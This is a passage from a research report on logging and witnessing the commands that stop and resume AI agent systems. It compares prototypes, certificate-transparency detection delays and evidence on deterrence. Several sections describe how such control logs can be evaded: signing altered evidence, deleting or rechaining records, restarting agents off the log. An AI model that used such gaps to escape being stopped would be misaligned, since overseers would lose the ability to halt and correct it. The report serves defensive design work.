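In the main test of forgery, Fernandez applied nine attacks to each of 200 signed blocks, and the software rejected all 1,800 results. It also detected all 500 attempts to tamper with the log file. In a replay test, the software accepted all 1,000 copies of the same block when it did not check the event number, because each copy was recent enough, but accepted the block only once when it did. These results are mostly evidence that the code works as intended, since the signature scheme already makes forgery impractical.

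The attacks did not include a keyholder who changes the evidence before signing it. Fernandez writes that a keyholder cannot alter the evidence undetected, but only the keyholder signs the evidence block, and none of the verifier's five checks compares the evidence with the software's own copy. The head of operations could replace a serious cause with a trivial one and sign the result, which would pass every check. An enforcement point could prevent this by signing the block before anyone else sees it.

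In Fernandez's simulated halts, the program that stood in for the keyholder approved all 1,800 restarts under its default settings. Under stricter settings it approved 1,037, refused 727 and recalibrated in 36 cases. Both runs counted as complete successes, because every halt ended in either automatic recovery or a signed decision. A log of valid signatures could therefore come from a signer who approves every restart.

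Fernandez used real language models only to measure how soon an agent's behaviour would drift far enough to cause a halt. Five of the six open models reached that point after an average of 151 to 264 steps, and the sixth did not reach it within 500. These results may help an operator decide when to halt an agent, but they do not show how people would use the power to restart one.

The tests also rejected any block whose evidence was more than 300 seconds old. Someone who took three days to decide about a stop would need fresh evidence or a much longer time limit. With a longer limit, the verifier would have to keep its list of used event numbers for just as long, even through a reboot.

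Anyone with a keyholder's public key can check the signature on a single block. Checking that nobody has deleted or reordered blocks requires the secret key that chains the log together, and whoever has that key can also rebuild the chain. A supplier who received one genuine block could not tell whether the company had withheld another. Fernandez suggests that later work replace the chain with a Merkle tree and anchor it to a public transparency log.

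### HaltProof

HaltProof is a small open-source tool that shuts down groups of computers and signs a record of what it did. It works through software that operators already use: Slurm and Kubernetes, which assign jobs to machines, and IPMI, which can switch a machine off remotely. Depending on the system, its halt command stops new jobs from starting, cuts machines off from the network or turns off their power. By default it only prints and records the plan, and the operator must add a flag to carry it out.

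Each record lists the machines, the commands, whether each step succeeded and who ran it, and includes the hash of the previous record. In the example of the three hundred agents, these records would show what the head of security had shut down. But HaltProof has no resume command, so an administrator would restart the machines with the ordinary tools, and the log would not record the restart.

HaltProof's log is a file on the operator's own computer, and the operator has the signing key. Outsiders who receive a copy can't tell whether it is the only version. The operator could delete the record of an embarrassing shutdown, recompute the later hashes and sign everything again. It could even use a new key, because each record includes the public key needed to check it, and HaltProof compares that key with a known one only if the reader supplies it. The operator can also type any name into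 the record and can skip signing.

Deleting the latest record is even easier, since no later record contains its hash. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, measured this weakness in their own logging prototype. With a hash chain alone, their verifier caught deletions at nine of ten positions in a log of 10,000 events but missed the deletion at the end. The last entry in a stop log may well be the restart that people want to check.

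HaltProof can send each signed record to another computer. If a regulator ran that computer, the company could no longer secretly delete records that had arrived, though it could turn this option off. The developers' 76 tests use stand-ins for the shutdown commands and do not run on a real cluster. Their documentation describes the tool as software for incident response and audits, and says it is not an "AI safety kill switch".

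### From a signed order to a stopped machine

A record that a command ran without an error does not prove that the agents stopped. In *Evidence Requirements for Agent Control Delivery and Outcome Reconciliation*, an Internet-Draft from September, Abak (2026) separates five steps: someone decides on a stop, a system sends it, an enforcement point receives it, the enforcement point applies or refuses it, and an observer sees the effect. Evidence for one step does not establish that the next occurred. A receipt from a transparency log shows only that somebody registered a statement.

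Suppose the three hundred agents run on four servers. Under Abak's rules, the company must finalize the list of servers before it looks at their replies, then give each server exactly one of seven results. If three servers acknowledge the stop and the fourth doesn't reply, the report must show three as confirmed and one as unconfirmed, and nobody may describe the stop as fully confirmed. If the company had compiled the list from the replies, the report would have omitted the fourth server.

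Four acknowledgements would cover only the four listed servers. Agents might be running on a fifth server that someone left off the list by mistake or on purpose. Abak therefore requires anyone who claims to have covered every server to give separate evidence that the list is complete. An acknowledgement also does not prove that the command took effect, and an observer who corroborates the effect has to be independent of both the sender and the enforcement point.

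Abak also points out that a stop does not undo work already under way. The supplier's Wednesday order could therefore be innocent, because an agent might have queued it on Monday before the shutdown. A stop log could help settle this if its entries recorded which tasks were still pending.

Abak's draft defines no log or message format, and it expires in March 2027. It is useful mainly as a list of fields for a stop log, because AGTP-LOG records a change in an agent's status but not which machines confirmed it.

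### Delay, storage and crashes

Several research prototypes log everything an agent does, which is much more demanding than logging only stop commands. Their measurements come from different machines and workloads, so they are more useful for estimating rough performance than for comparing the designs' speed.

| Prototype | Delay per entry | Other measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Flight Recorder (Bindschaedler and colleagues) | 0.048 milliseconds (median) | 512 bytes per event |
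| PunkGo (Zhang) | 0.7 to 1.3 milliseconds (median) | About 400 actions a second |
| RuntimeGuard-AI V2, in memory | 0.14 milliseconds (median) | About 27,200 requests a second |
| RuntimeGuard-AI V2, saved to disk | 16 milliseconds (median) | About 240 requests a second |
| NovaFabric, many machines at once | 26.8 seconds or more for the slowest 1% | At most 61.6 requests a second |

The two rows for RuntimeGuard-AI differ because the program either saves each record to disk before it replies or leaves it in memory for the time being. A record held only in memory is lost if the power fails. Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, argues that a system that replies before saving a record can't guarantee that the record will survive a crash. The prototype therefore returns a signed receipt showing whether the record is on disk. Beshane built the prototype after the released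 software failed to reproduce performance claims in an earlier paper on the same system.

The slower option is clearly better for a stop log. An order that cuts the power could destroy the only record of itself, and waiting 16 milliseconds for the disk would prevent that while barely reducing safety. The enforcement point should limit the wait, however, so that a broken disk can't block a stop.

The figures in *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) come from an experiment with 314 machines in ten regions. The server lost no records, but it could not accept them any faster as the load grew ninefold. A half-minute delay would be tolerable for a resume command. But if a log received every action of every agent as well as the stops, an urgent entry might wait behind thousands of routine ones, which is a good reason to keep stop commands in a separate log.

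Bindschaedler and colleagues also tested a substitute for witnesses. Their recorder periodically writes a hash of the latest batch of events to a public blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together. A company that showed two versions of its log would be caught because only one could match the blockchain. This was the only configuration they tested that detected such a split view, and it did so in all ten attempts.

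The estimated cost is $2.30 for 100,000 events in batches of 100 on a cheaper network built on top of the Ethereum blockchain, or about a quarter of a cent for each of the 1,000 writes. On Ethereum itself, each write would cost about $7 at the assumed prices. A stop log with a few entries a month could afford to write each one separately. The blockchain holds only hashes, so readers would still need to get the entries from another source.

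### Events that never reach the recorder

All these prototypes can protect the integrity of what they record. They differ more in what they offer on completeness.

Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness of the log from their goals. If an agent's action bypasses the recording program, the log does not record it, and an operator can also drop an event before its batch is sealed. They propose running the recording program in protected hardware that can prove to outsiders that the program is unmodified, but they have not built this. Beshane likewise excludes actions that bypass the guarded part of the software, and adds that whoever has the signing key can suppress records that are not yet in a signed batch.

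Zhang claims that the log is complete, but only for actions that pass the program's checks on permissions and budget. The program does not log refused actions. A stop log built this way would omit failed attempts to restart agents, which could be the first sign of a stolen key. The program also relies on agents to run commands and report the results, and it checks the format of a report but not whether it is true. Zhang's closest equivalent to a stop is a hold on a single action. The log records the request for approval and what follows, and the agent can continue other work during the hold.

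Seyedkazemi Ardebili tried to measure how much NovaFabric missed. In ten test scenarios, it recorded every expected call to a model or a tool, but only 65% of the kinds of evidence that the scenarios were supposed to produce, because it does not yet record the other kinds. This measurement requires knowing in advance what should have happened, and when a restart is kept quiet, the person who knows is usually the one hiding it. The paper also notes that whoever keeps the signing key can sign a false record that no later check will detect.

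The most promising system is not yet fully built. *Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) describes a program that sits between agents and the tools they use, such as payment or ordering systems. Each agent needs a signed mandate listing what it may do, and the program logs every request it permits or refuses. The tools accept connections only from this program, so an agent can't use them by going around it.

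This could supply some of the outside enforcement that browsers provide for certificate logs. If an independent party ran such a program and the suppliers in the example accepted orders only through it, the company could restart its agents in secret but could not use them to place orders. The arrangement would not affect agents that work entirely inside the company, or suppliers who accept orders by email.

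Revoking a mandate is the nearest thing to a stop command in Racioppi's design. The person who granted the mandate signs the revocation, and the program records it. If the program goes too long without an up-to-date list of revocations, it refuses requests, so disconnecting the program keeps the agents from acting. A browser that goes too long without updates, by contrast, stops enforcing the certificate rule. Racioppi has not yet reported measurements but plans to check, among other things, whether the log still captures every request when parts of the system fail. The design relies on outside timestamps to expose tampering, and Racioppi acknowledges that an operator could suppress entries before the next timestamp.

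### The designs compared

The table covers the designs that keep their own log and are publicly documented in enough detail to compare. "Live system" means AI agents doing real work for someone during the test.

| Design | Stop logged | Resume logged | Key change logged | Publicly readable | Independently witnessed | Tested on a live system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGTP-LOG (Hood) | Yes, except pauses within a session | Yes, afterwards | No | Intended, but with no way to list entries | Left to a future version | No test reported |
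| Accountability Proof Block (Fernandez) | Only halts that need a signed decision | Yes, if a keyholder signs | Yes | No | No | No, simulated agents |
| HaltProof | Yes | No | No | No | No, but can send copies elsewhere | No, simulated commands |
| Agent Flight Recorder (Bindschaedler and colleagues) | No separate entry | No separate entry | No | Hashes only | No, uses a public blockchain | No, but replayed five real agent runs |
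| RuntimeGuard-AI V2 (Beshane) | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| PunkGo (Zhang) | Holds on single actions | Approvals of held actions | No | Only if the owner exports it | No | No |
| NovaFabric (Seyedkazemi Ardebili) | No separate entry | No separate entry | Not described | Only if the owner exports it | No, uses outside timestamps | No, test workloads |
| Mandato (Racioppi) | Revoked mandates | Not as a separate entry | Not described | No, meant for auditors | No, plans outside timestamps | No, still under construction |

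The columns for key changes and witnesses are nearly empty, although messaging apps already log key changes and public witnesses already countersign other logs. Someone building a stop log could combine these methods with Hood's entry types, Fernandez's signed decisions and Abak's server-by-server results. The last column is harder to fill, because an organisation would have to be willing to stop a working AI system and publish the record. A scheduled drill, like the monthly test in the example, would be enough to measure how long a real stop command takes to reach a public log and check whether every server stops.

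## How long detection takes in deployed certificate logs

Nobody appears to have published the results of such a drill, so the best measurements of detection delay come from certificate logs. The delay has four parts:

1. Publication lasts from the improper act until the entry is in the public log.
2. Retrieval lasts from then until a monitor has copied the entry and can show it to the people concerned.
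3. Recognition lasts until somebody realises that the entry is improper.
4. Response lasts until somebody has undone the act.

Detection ends when someone able to respond notices the problem, but a wrongly restarted system keeps running until that person acts. With certificates, publication usually takes minutes or less, and retrieval takes hours or days. Recognition has taken from a few days to a year and a half, and response from a day to three years.

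### Publication

Operators of older logs have 24 hours to add a certificate. If an operator misses that deadline, browsers still accept the certificate because they check only the receipt, but the domain owner can't find it in that log. Browser makers therefore treat a missed deadline as a failure of the log, even if the operator adds the entry later. They may stop trusting the log, which, as Aas points out, disrupts everyone who depends on it and leaves fewer logs for everyone else.

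The newer logs issue a receipt only once the entry is in the tree, and the receipt includes the entry's position in the log. They are called static logs because readers download fixed files instead of sending queries that a database has to answer.

Chrome's one-minute limit covers the time until readers can get an entry. An engineer asked on the mailing list why the limit wasn't zero for a log that works this way. Joe DeBlasio of the Chrome team replied, in the discussion below Google Chrome's announcement, that an operator could assign an entry its position and publish it slightly later. Copies also take time to spread through the network.

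When Chrome began accepting static logs in March 2025, it still required at least one receipt from an older log, both to guard against failures in the new software and to give monitors time to adapt. In November, when Chrome had approved static logs from three operators, DeBlasio (2025) proposed dropping that requirement in *Discussion*. Google Chrome's current policy no longer contains it, so a certificate can now rely entirely on logs with the one-minute limit.

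Even the older logs usually add certificates well before their deadline. *Certificate Transparency Revisited* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2024) found that almost all log operators added certificates within a few minutes, and concluded that monitors cause most of the delay before a domain owner can see a bad certificate.

### Retrieval

Domain owners could read the logs themselves, but few have the resources, so most use a monitoring service. Li, Lin and colleagues calculated in *Certificate Transparency in the Wild* (2019) that reading the logs meant downloading at least 28 GB a day in 2018. Andrew Ayer, who founded the monitoring company SSLMate, wrote in December 2025 that the company needs a 51 TB database to hold the contents of every log.

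Li and colleagues tested five of these services with 102 certificates obtained for their own domains. Four returned every certificate within eight hours of its submission to the logs. Facebook's service took about 55 hours to return some certificates and was still missing 21 in early February 2019, three to four weeks after they were issued.

They also searched for the certificates of the 1,000 most popular websites and compared each service's results with the combined results of all five. The services missed between 12.6% and 52.3% of the combined results. In Kimura's mailing-list thread *Reliability of Monitors* (2023), Ayer disputes the findings about SSLMate. According to Ayer, the researchers read only the first of several pages of results and counted certificates that browsers would have rejected. When Ayer asked, they could not name one valid certificate that SSLMate had missed.

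In a longer test, Sun and colleagues searched six services every day for 52 days in early 2020, looking for the certificates of about 4,000 domains. The searches returned 964,050 different certificates.

| Service | Missed in at least one search | Never returned | Time to return nearly all the late ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| crt.sh | 8.4% | None | 6 days |
| Google | 9.9% | 2.1% | 2 days |
| Censys | 21.4% | 0.3% | 15 days |
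| SSLMate | 32.2% | None | 2 days |
| Entrust | 64.5% | 53.7% | 34 days |
| Facebook | 65.7% | 39.9% | 4 days |

The third column matters more than the second, since a certificate that turns up late is still detectable. The third column also supports Ayer, because SSLMate eventually returned every certificate. Most of its misses came from searches that failed with an error message, so the user would know to try again. Entrust and Facebook lost certificates without showing an error. Entrust returned at most 5,000 results per search, and Facebook dropped or repeated certificates when it split results across pages.

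An attacker could exploit such faults. Entrust's search was case-sensitive, so Sun and colleagues point out that a search for the ordinary spelling would have missed a forged certificate for "WwW.fAceBOoK.cOm". Browsers ignore case and would have accepted it. A stop log could have the same problem if companies could write an AI system's name in several ways.

These figures are more than six years old, and Sun and colleagues told the services about the faults. They also tested only searches, but many domain owners rely on automatic alerts. Still, the figures show that the services that read a log can be unreliable even if the log itself is perfect.

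### Recognition: the Fina certificates

Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian certificate authority Fina issued 12 certificates for the internet address 1.1.1.1 without permission from Cloudflare, the internet company that runs a public service there. Millions of devices use the service to look up where to find websites, so an impostor could have sent them to the wrong place. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) lists when Fina issued and revoked each certificate.

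| Certificates | Issued | Revoked |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | February 2024 to July 2025 | Within 33 minutes |
| 3 | September and October 2024 | 6 November 2024 |
| 1 | 28 June 2025 | 18 July 2025 |
| 3 | May, July and August 2025 | 4 September 2025, after the public reports |

Fina explained that the certificates were for internal testing and that someone had entered the wrong address. The quick revocations suggest that Fina's staff noticed some of the mistakes at once, but they kept making mistakes.

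All 12 certificates were in the public logs. Cloudflare mentions no unlogged ones, but it checked for others by searching the logs, which could not have revealed unlogged certificates. Cloudflare calls the detection lucky, because Fina had little reason to log anything. Chrome, Firefox, Android and Apple devices did not trust Fina's certificates, so their makers could not make Fina log them. Chrome's June 2026 rule that authorities must log certificates before issuing them would not have applied to Fina. Microsoft did trust Fina's certificates, and most of the software that uses services like 1.1.1.1 doesn't check for receipts.

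Cloudflare was unusually well placed to notice, since it runs certificate logs and a service that alerts customers to unexpected certificates. It gives three reasons for its failure. The service did not send alerts about certificates for IP addresses. Even if it had, Cloudflare had not filtered the alerts well enough for its staff to keep up with the enormous number of certificates issued for its domains. And because the alerts were so noisy, Cloudflare had not turned them on for all of its domains.

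The first public report was a post on the forum Hacker News on 1 September 2025, 561 days after the first certificate. Over the next two days, two people reported the problem through Cloudflare's programme for security researchers, but staff misjudged both reports. The right team at Cloudflare learned of the problem from a message to a Certificate Transparency mailing list at 10:59 UTC on 3 September, more than two days after the Hacker News post.

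The response was much faster. Cloudflare alerted Fina and Microsoft within an hour and a half. Microsoft began blocking the certificates that evening, and Fina had revoked the last of them by 06:33 the next morning, less than 20 hours after Cloudflare's team picked up the message. In Fina's own account, *Financijska agencija (Fina): Mis-issued certificates*, Perincic credits Microsoft with telling Fina about the problem.

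Youfu Zhang's *Incident Report* (2025), a message to a separate mailing list run by Mozilla, listed the three certificates for 1.1.1.1 that were still valid on 3 September. Once people knew where to look, they found more problems in evidence that had been available all along. By the next day, readers of Mozilla's list had pointed out an apparently improper certificate for 2.2.2.2, an address assigned to Oracle, and others for private network addresses or for names containing spaces. Cloudflare found no sign that anyone had misused the certificates for 1.1.1.1, although it could not rule out interception outside its own network.

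### Response: Symantec

Google recognised a similar mistake much sooner. On 14 September 2015, a certificate authority owned by the security company Symantec created a precertificate for google.com that Google had not requested. *Improved Digital Certificate Security* (Somogyi and Eijdenberg, 2015) reports that Google found it in the logs, blocked it in Chrome and announced it four days later. The four parts of the delay therefore took at most four days in total.

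The precertificate was in the logs only because it was for an extended validation certificate, which requires a more thorough check of the applicant's identity. Chrome had required logging for these certificates since January 2015 but not yet for ordinary ones. According to Mozilla's *CA/Symantec Issues*, Symantec had been issuing improper test certificates since 2009. For more than six years, few of the people affected could see them.

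Symantec first admitted to issuing 23 test certificates. *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (Sleevi, 2015) reports that Google then found several more that Symantec's investigation had missed, "using only the Certificate Transparency logs and a few minutes of work". After another audit, Symantec reported a further 164 certificates for 76 domains and 2,458 for domains that nobody had registered. Most of the total came from Symantec's internal records. Google ordered Symantec to log all its new certificates from June 2016 and to undergo an outside security audit.

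In January 2017 Ayer searched the logs again and found more suspicious certificates. Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) describes the investigation that followed. Symantec had let several other organisations issue certificates without proper oversight, and had known for some time about security weaknesses at those organisations. Google and other browser makers decided to stop trusting all certificates from Symantec's existing systems, and Symantec sold its certificate business to DigiCert.

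Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI* describes how Chrome stopped trusting Symantec's certificates in stages, to give websites time to replace them. The last stage began in October 2018, three years after the google.com precertificate and 21 months after Ayer's search. Google could block one certificate in days because that affected nobody else, but removing an authority that much of the web depended on was far harder. A regulator that wanted to take stop and resume keys away from a major AI company might face the same difficulty.

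### When the log fails

Ayer, in *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures*, a talk from October 2025, counts 23 failures since 2016. Sixteen were fatal to the log.

| Failure | Number | Fatal |
|---|---|---|
| Operator issued a receipt but never added the entry | 6 | 6 |
| Operator added entries after the deadline | 5 | 0 |
| Outage of several days | 5 | 3 |
| Inconsistent signed tree heads | 4 | 4 |
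| Lost data | 1 | 1 |
| Inconsistent entry | 1 | 1 |
| Compromised private key | 1 | 1 |

Ayer blames six of the failures, and probably four more, on software that returned receipts before adding the entries. Six others came from storing the log in a database, which makes recovery after a fault slower and riskier. Cosmic rays, which can flip a bit in a computer's memory, caused two. Size can also be a problem. In *DigiCert working to address log issues* (2025), a mailing-list discussion, the operator recommended shutting down a log that had reached 1.25 billion entries, because its software had been tested only up to a billion.

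At least three of the four cases of inconsistent tree heads were accidents. One operator reused a live log's key for a test log, another botched a database recovery, and a third connected a test log to the live log's storage. Any of these could look like a split view to an outsider.

Chrome treats nearly every log failure as if it were deliberate, according to *Upcoming Retirement of DigiCert Log Server 2* (O'Brien, 2020). An attacker may have obtained the DigiCert log's signing key on 2 May 2020 through a flaw in the software that managed its servers. DigiCert stopped accepting entries early on 4 May. Chrome announced the log's retirement on 6 May, and it took effect on 19 May.

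Chrome continued to count receipts from the day or so in which the attacker might have had the key. When a mailing-list reader questioned this, O'Brien replied that an earlier cut-off would have broken legitimate certificates without protecting anyone, because every certificate also needed a receipt from another log that Chrome still trusted. A stop log used without a second log would lack that protection. After a key theft, the enforcement point would have to either accept proofs that might be forged or keep every stopped system off until a new log was ready.

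Feisty Duck's *Sabre CT log issued invalid SCTs* describes a log that issued receipts with invalid signatures during an outage. Some certificate authorities put these receipts into working certificates without checking them. An enforcement point that also failed to check receipts might treat any message from the log as permission to restart.

Chrome's engineers check the logs continuously and take turns handling incidents. Acer (2025) states in *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs* that they aim to respond within 24 hours and that every log must be available 99% of the time. That standard permits 3.65 days of downtime a year, which would be too much for a stop log that has to approve every restart. If the enforcement point accepted a proof from either of two such logs, and they failed independently, both would be down at once for only about 53 minutes a year. Two logs that shared software or a cloud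 provider would be down together for longer.

### An estimate for a stop log

Suppose 1,000 companies use one stop log. Each logs a stop command and a resume command in a monthly test, and makes ten other entries a year. That comes to 34,000 entries a year, or about 93 a day. At 2 KB each, a year's entries would take up 68 MB. In 2018, the certificate logs in Li and colleagues' smallest useful set received that much every three or four minutes.

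Anyone could therefore keep a complete copy of the log on a phone, and the faults of the certificate monitors would be easy to avoid. Running the log would also be cheap. *Waiting for Static CT Logs* (Ristić, 2025) puts the cost of one static certificate log at about $10,000 a year, and a stop log would need a tiny fraction of its storage.

Suppose a thief uses the head of operations' stolen key to sign a resume command for the three hundred agents and submits it to the log. The table estimates how long the agents would run if the log and its readers worked well, and how long they would run if both were neglected. The times in the first column are assumptions, while those in the second come from certificate logs.

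| Part of the delay | Well run | Neglected | Source of the second figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | None, because the command must be public before it takes effect | 1 day | Limit for the older logs |
| Retrieval | 5 minutes, if a monitor checks that often | 2 days | Fastest services in Sun and colleagues' test |
| Recognition | 30 minutes, if an alert wakes the head of security | 99 days | Age of the oldest Fina certificate still valid when Cloudflare's team learned of the problem, less the first two parts |
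| Response | 1 minute, to sign a new stop command | 19 hours | Time until Fina revoked that certificate |
| Total | 36 minutes | About 103 days | |

The second total is not a worst case, because the first Fina certificate went unreported for much longer. The estimate also does not cover a restart that nobody logged.

Recognition accounts for most of the time in both columns. Checking the log every minute instead of every five would save four minutes at best, and replacing an old log with a static one would save one day out of 103. If the head of security slept through the alert until 08:00, a thief who restarted the agents at 02:10 would have nearly six hours. The operator of a stop log should therefore spend money on people who answer alerts before it spends more on frequent checks or faster logs.

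The estimate also gives some support to an enforced wait between publication and restart. If it takes 35 minutes to recognise an improper command in the well-run version, a one-hour wait would usually let the head of security block the command before any agent started.

### Who plays the domain owner's part

Google recognised the Symantec precertificate as unauthorised because it knew which certificates it had ordered. In a stop log, who has the equivalent knowledge depends on the type of entry.

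| Entry | Who would know that it is improper | When that may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Stop command | The company whose system it halts | The company can't tell whether a government's stated reason is genuine |
| Resume command | Whoever ordered the stop | That person has left, or agreed under pressure |
| Key change | The person whose key it adds, replaces or removes | Nobody outside the company recognises a new name |

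With only 34 entries a year, each company's key holders could receive a message about every entry and confirm or dispute it. This would avoid the volume of alerts that overwhelmed Cloudflare. The check would work well against a thief or a single dishonest employee.

Detection would not work when the company itself is at fault. If the head of security stops the agents after an accident and the chief executive has them restarted before anyone has found the cause, everyone who knows the restart is improper works for the company. A regulator, an insurer or a supplier can read the resume command but may not know whether it was justified.

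One remedy is to list the conditions for a restart in the stop command. These could include who must sign, the earliest permitted time, and the tests the system has to pass. The resume command would then have to include the hash of a test report. A monitor's software could check all of this without any other information about the company, but it could not check whether the report was honest. A regulator could ask to see the report.

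In June 2026, a perfect log would have let members of Congress see the command to resume Anthropic's models, but they could not have judged whether it was premature because conditions of this kind were missing.

Someone must also be assigned to read the logs. Cloudflare had the expertise, the data and a strong interest in finding the Fina certificates, and still missed them. In the discussion that Kimura started, Matt Palmer argued that domain owners who want a complete service should have it promised in their contract with the monitor, since otherwise they have no grounds for complaint. An insurer could demand such a contract before covering an AI system, or a law could make a regulator's duty officer responsible for reading the logs.

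The company could easily test the monitor by submitting an improper resume command for a harmless test system every few months, without warning, and timing how long it takes for someone to report it. The Fina certificates were an accidental test of this kind for Cloudflare.

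## Whether being recorded deters abuse

In a well-run stop log, someone would notice a thief's resume command about half an hour after it appeared. A person who expects such quick detection may decide not to try. But a log could expose every abuse of the power to stop AI systems without preventing any, so a claim that logging deters abuse needs separate evidence.

### The chance of getting caught, the penalty and the gain

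In the usual model of deterrence, a person compares the gain from an abuse, G, with the penalty, F, multiplied by the chance of getting caught and punished, p. The threat of punishment works when

p × F > G

A log can raise p. It can't raise F, because employers, courts and legislatures set the penalty.

Suppose the head of operations would earn a $50,000 bonus by restarting the three hundred agents before anyone has found out why they misbehaved. Getting caught would cost $400,000 in lost salary and fines. That penalty deters the restart only if p, the probability of getting caught, is above 12.5%, which is $50,000 divided by $400,000.

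Several things have to happen before a penalty is imposed. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the restart leaves a trace in the log, a 90% chance that someone reads it, a 50% chance that the reader realises the restart was improper, and a 60% chance that the company or a court then acts. Multiplying these gives a p of 24.3%. If the chance that someone reads the log is only 20%, p falls to 5.4%. The table uses these invented figures and assumes a p of 5% when the only record is a file the company can edit.

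| Situation | p | Penalty | Expected cost of the abuse | Does the threat work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editable log file | 5% | $400,000 | $20,000 | No |
| Editable log file, doubled penalty | 5% | $800,000 | $40,000 | No |
| Public log that someone usually reads | 24.3% | $400,000 | $97,200 | Yes |
| Public log that people seldom read | 5.4% | $400,000 | $21,600 | No |

A public log without regular readers is hardly better at deterring abuse than the editable file. The number of readers also wouldn't matter if abuse carried no penalty, and a government official who orders an improper halt may well face none. In the certificate system, by contrast, browser makers could punish Symantec by refusing to trust its certificates.

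The model leaves out two things. People act on what they believe p to be, and someone who has never heard of anyone reading the log may think p is near zero. A log can also reduce the gain. If the bonus depends on three days of sales, and a monitor's alert leads to a new stop command within the hour, the restart brings little gain.

### Certainty and severity

In the model, doubling the chance of getting caught has the same effect as doubling the penalty, but research on crime suggests the chance matters more. Nagin's *Deterrence*, a review of that research, reports far more evidence that certainty of punishment deters people than that severity does. One possible explanation is that getting caught has bad consequences whatever the sentence, such as other people's disapproval. The US National Institute of Justice also stresses certainty, and says scientists have found no evidence that harsher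 prison terms discourage offenders from committing more crimes.

These findings favour a public log, which would deter abuse mainly by making people more certain of being caught, and also by making getting caught more embarrassing. In *Perceptual Deterrence*, a review for policymakers, Tyler (2024) agrees that the perceived certainty of punishment matters most, but reports that deterrence is an expensive way to get small gains in compliance and that other approaches do at least as well for less.

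An essay from Cambridge University Press (2025) argues that the certainty, severity and speed of punishment interact, so researchers can't judge any of them alone. Harsher penalties may deter almost no abuse when the chance of punishment is low. By the same reasoning, even if a log makes punishment more likely, it may have almost no effect when the penalty is trivial.

Most of this research concerns ordinary crime. The people who sign stop and resume commands would probably have more reputation to lose than most offenders, but some would also have more power to avoid punishment.

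### A trial with hospital staff

The closest thing to an experiment on recorded access comes from a large academic medical centre, where monitoring software flagged staff who opened the records of patients they were not treating. Jiang, Culbertson and Bai (2022), in *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access*, followed the 444 people it flagged between January and July 2018.

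In the trial, 219 of the 444 employees, chosen at random, received an email on the night of the access. It said that the hospital had identified them as having opened a record without a known work-related purpose, and that this was a privacy violation. The other 225 received no email. The hospital disciplined nobody until the trial was over.

| | Received the email | Heard nothing |
|---|---|---|
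| Staff | 219 | 225 |
| Staff who did it again | 4 (2%) | 90 (40%) |
| Repeat violations | 4 | 326 |

Of the 326 repeat violations by staff who heard nothing after their first violation, 313 involved the same patient. This lasting interest in one person's records is more like targeted abuse than idle curiosity.

For a stop log, the result for the people who got no email matters more. The software recorded both groups equally, yet 40% of the people who got no email did it again. The email left the penalty unchanged but showed recipients that someone was watching. In the model, it raised their perceived p. It may also have reminded some of them of a rule they had forgotten, which would be a different effect.

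The trial covered one hospital and only people who had already broken the rule, so it can't show whether monitoring prevents a first violation. Its title calls it nonrandomized, although the methods describe random selection. The methods also include a sentence about Medicaid costs that seems to belong to a different study. Culbertson worked for Protenus, a company that sells this kind of monitoring. These weaknesses are unlikely to explain the gap between 2% and 40%, but the finding needs repeating, and no newer trial appears to have repeated it. No trial appears to have compared staff who knew about a public log with staff who had none.

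A monitor of a stop log could send a similar email at almost no cost. Within minutes of every resume command, the monitor could tell the person who signed it who had read the entry and what that reader planned to check.

### Indian internet shutdowns

India requires its governments to publish one kind of stop order, the order to suspend internet access. State governments often issue these orders for a district or a whole state, usually citing public order, and telecom companies carry them out. In *Anuradha Bhasin v. Union of India* (2020), the Supreme Court ruled that the authorities must publish these orders and give detailed reasons. It also banned indefinite shutdowns and required a committee to review each order within five working days, according to a summary by the Indian digital rights group SFLC.in.

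Most states have not complied. *India: Internet Shutdowns Hurt Vulnerable Communities*, by Human Rights Watch and the Internet Freedom Foundation, found that in the first years after the ruling, 11 of the 18 states that had shut down the internet had not published their orders as directed. Many of the published orders did not justify the claimed risk to public safety. *Curtains over Connectivity* (Maheshwari and Daka, 2024) reports that there were 428 shutdowns between 2020 and 2024 and that most of the state governments responsible still did not publish their orders.

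In February 2024 the Supreme Court directed governments to publish all such orders, according to a campaign text on the blog Mahiti Adhikar (2025). New rules that took effect that November also require publication and limit each suspension to 15 days. SFLC.in reviewed orders from 2025 and 2026 and found that governments had sent most of them only to their own departments and the telecom companies. Several cited laws that the new rules had replaced, and orders in Assam applied "until further orders".

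The digital rights group Access Now counts shutdowns every year, most recently in *Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance* (Rosson and Anthonio, 2026). Vision IAS (2026), an Indian exam-preparation service, lists the group's figures for India:

| 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 134 | 121 | 108 | 108 | 85 | 116 | 84 | 65 |

There were 566 shutdowns in the six years from 2020. The 2025 total was 46% below the 2019 total, but publication is unlikely to be the main reason. Most governments did not publish their orders, the decline began before the ruling, and the total rose again to 116 in 2023.

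Internet shutdowns have come to light more often than the poor compliance suggests, because people notice when their connection stops working. Campaigners could count shutdowns without seeing the orders, but they often couldn't find out who had ordered a shutdown, on what grounds or until when. Users would notice a halt to a widely used AI service just as readily, but they might not learn the reasons for it either.

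We don't yet know whether publication reduces unjustified shutdowns, because governments have hardly tried it. A fair test would compare states before and after they started publishing, with states that never published as a control. SFLC.in points out that the 2024 rules set up no central repository and no meaningful penalty for failing to publish. In the model, p is therefore low and F is close to zero, which gives little reason to expect deterrence.

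The telecom companies could solve the first of these problems. They receive every order, so a law could require them to publish each one they carry out, just as a stopped AI company could log its own halt.

### Freezes on public blockchains

Many programs that hold money on a public blockchain let their owners pause all transfers or freeze one account. The blockchain records each of these commands where anyone can read it, so nobody has to be persuaded to publish them.

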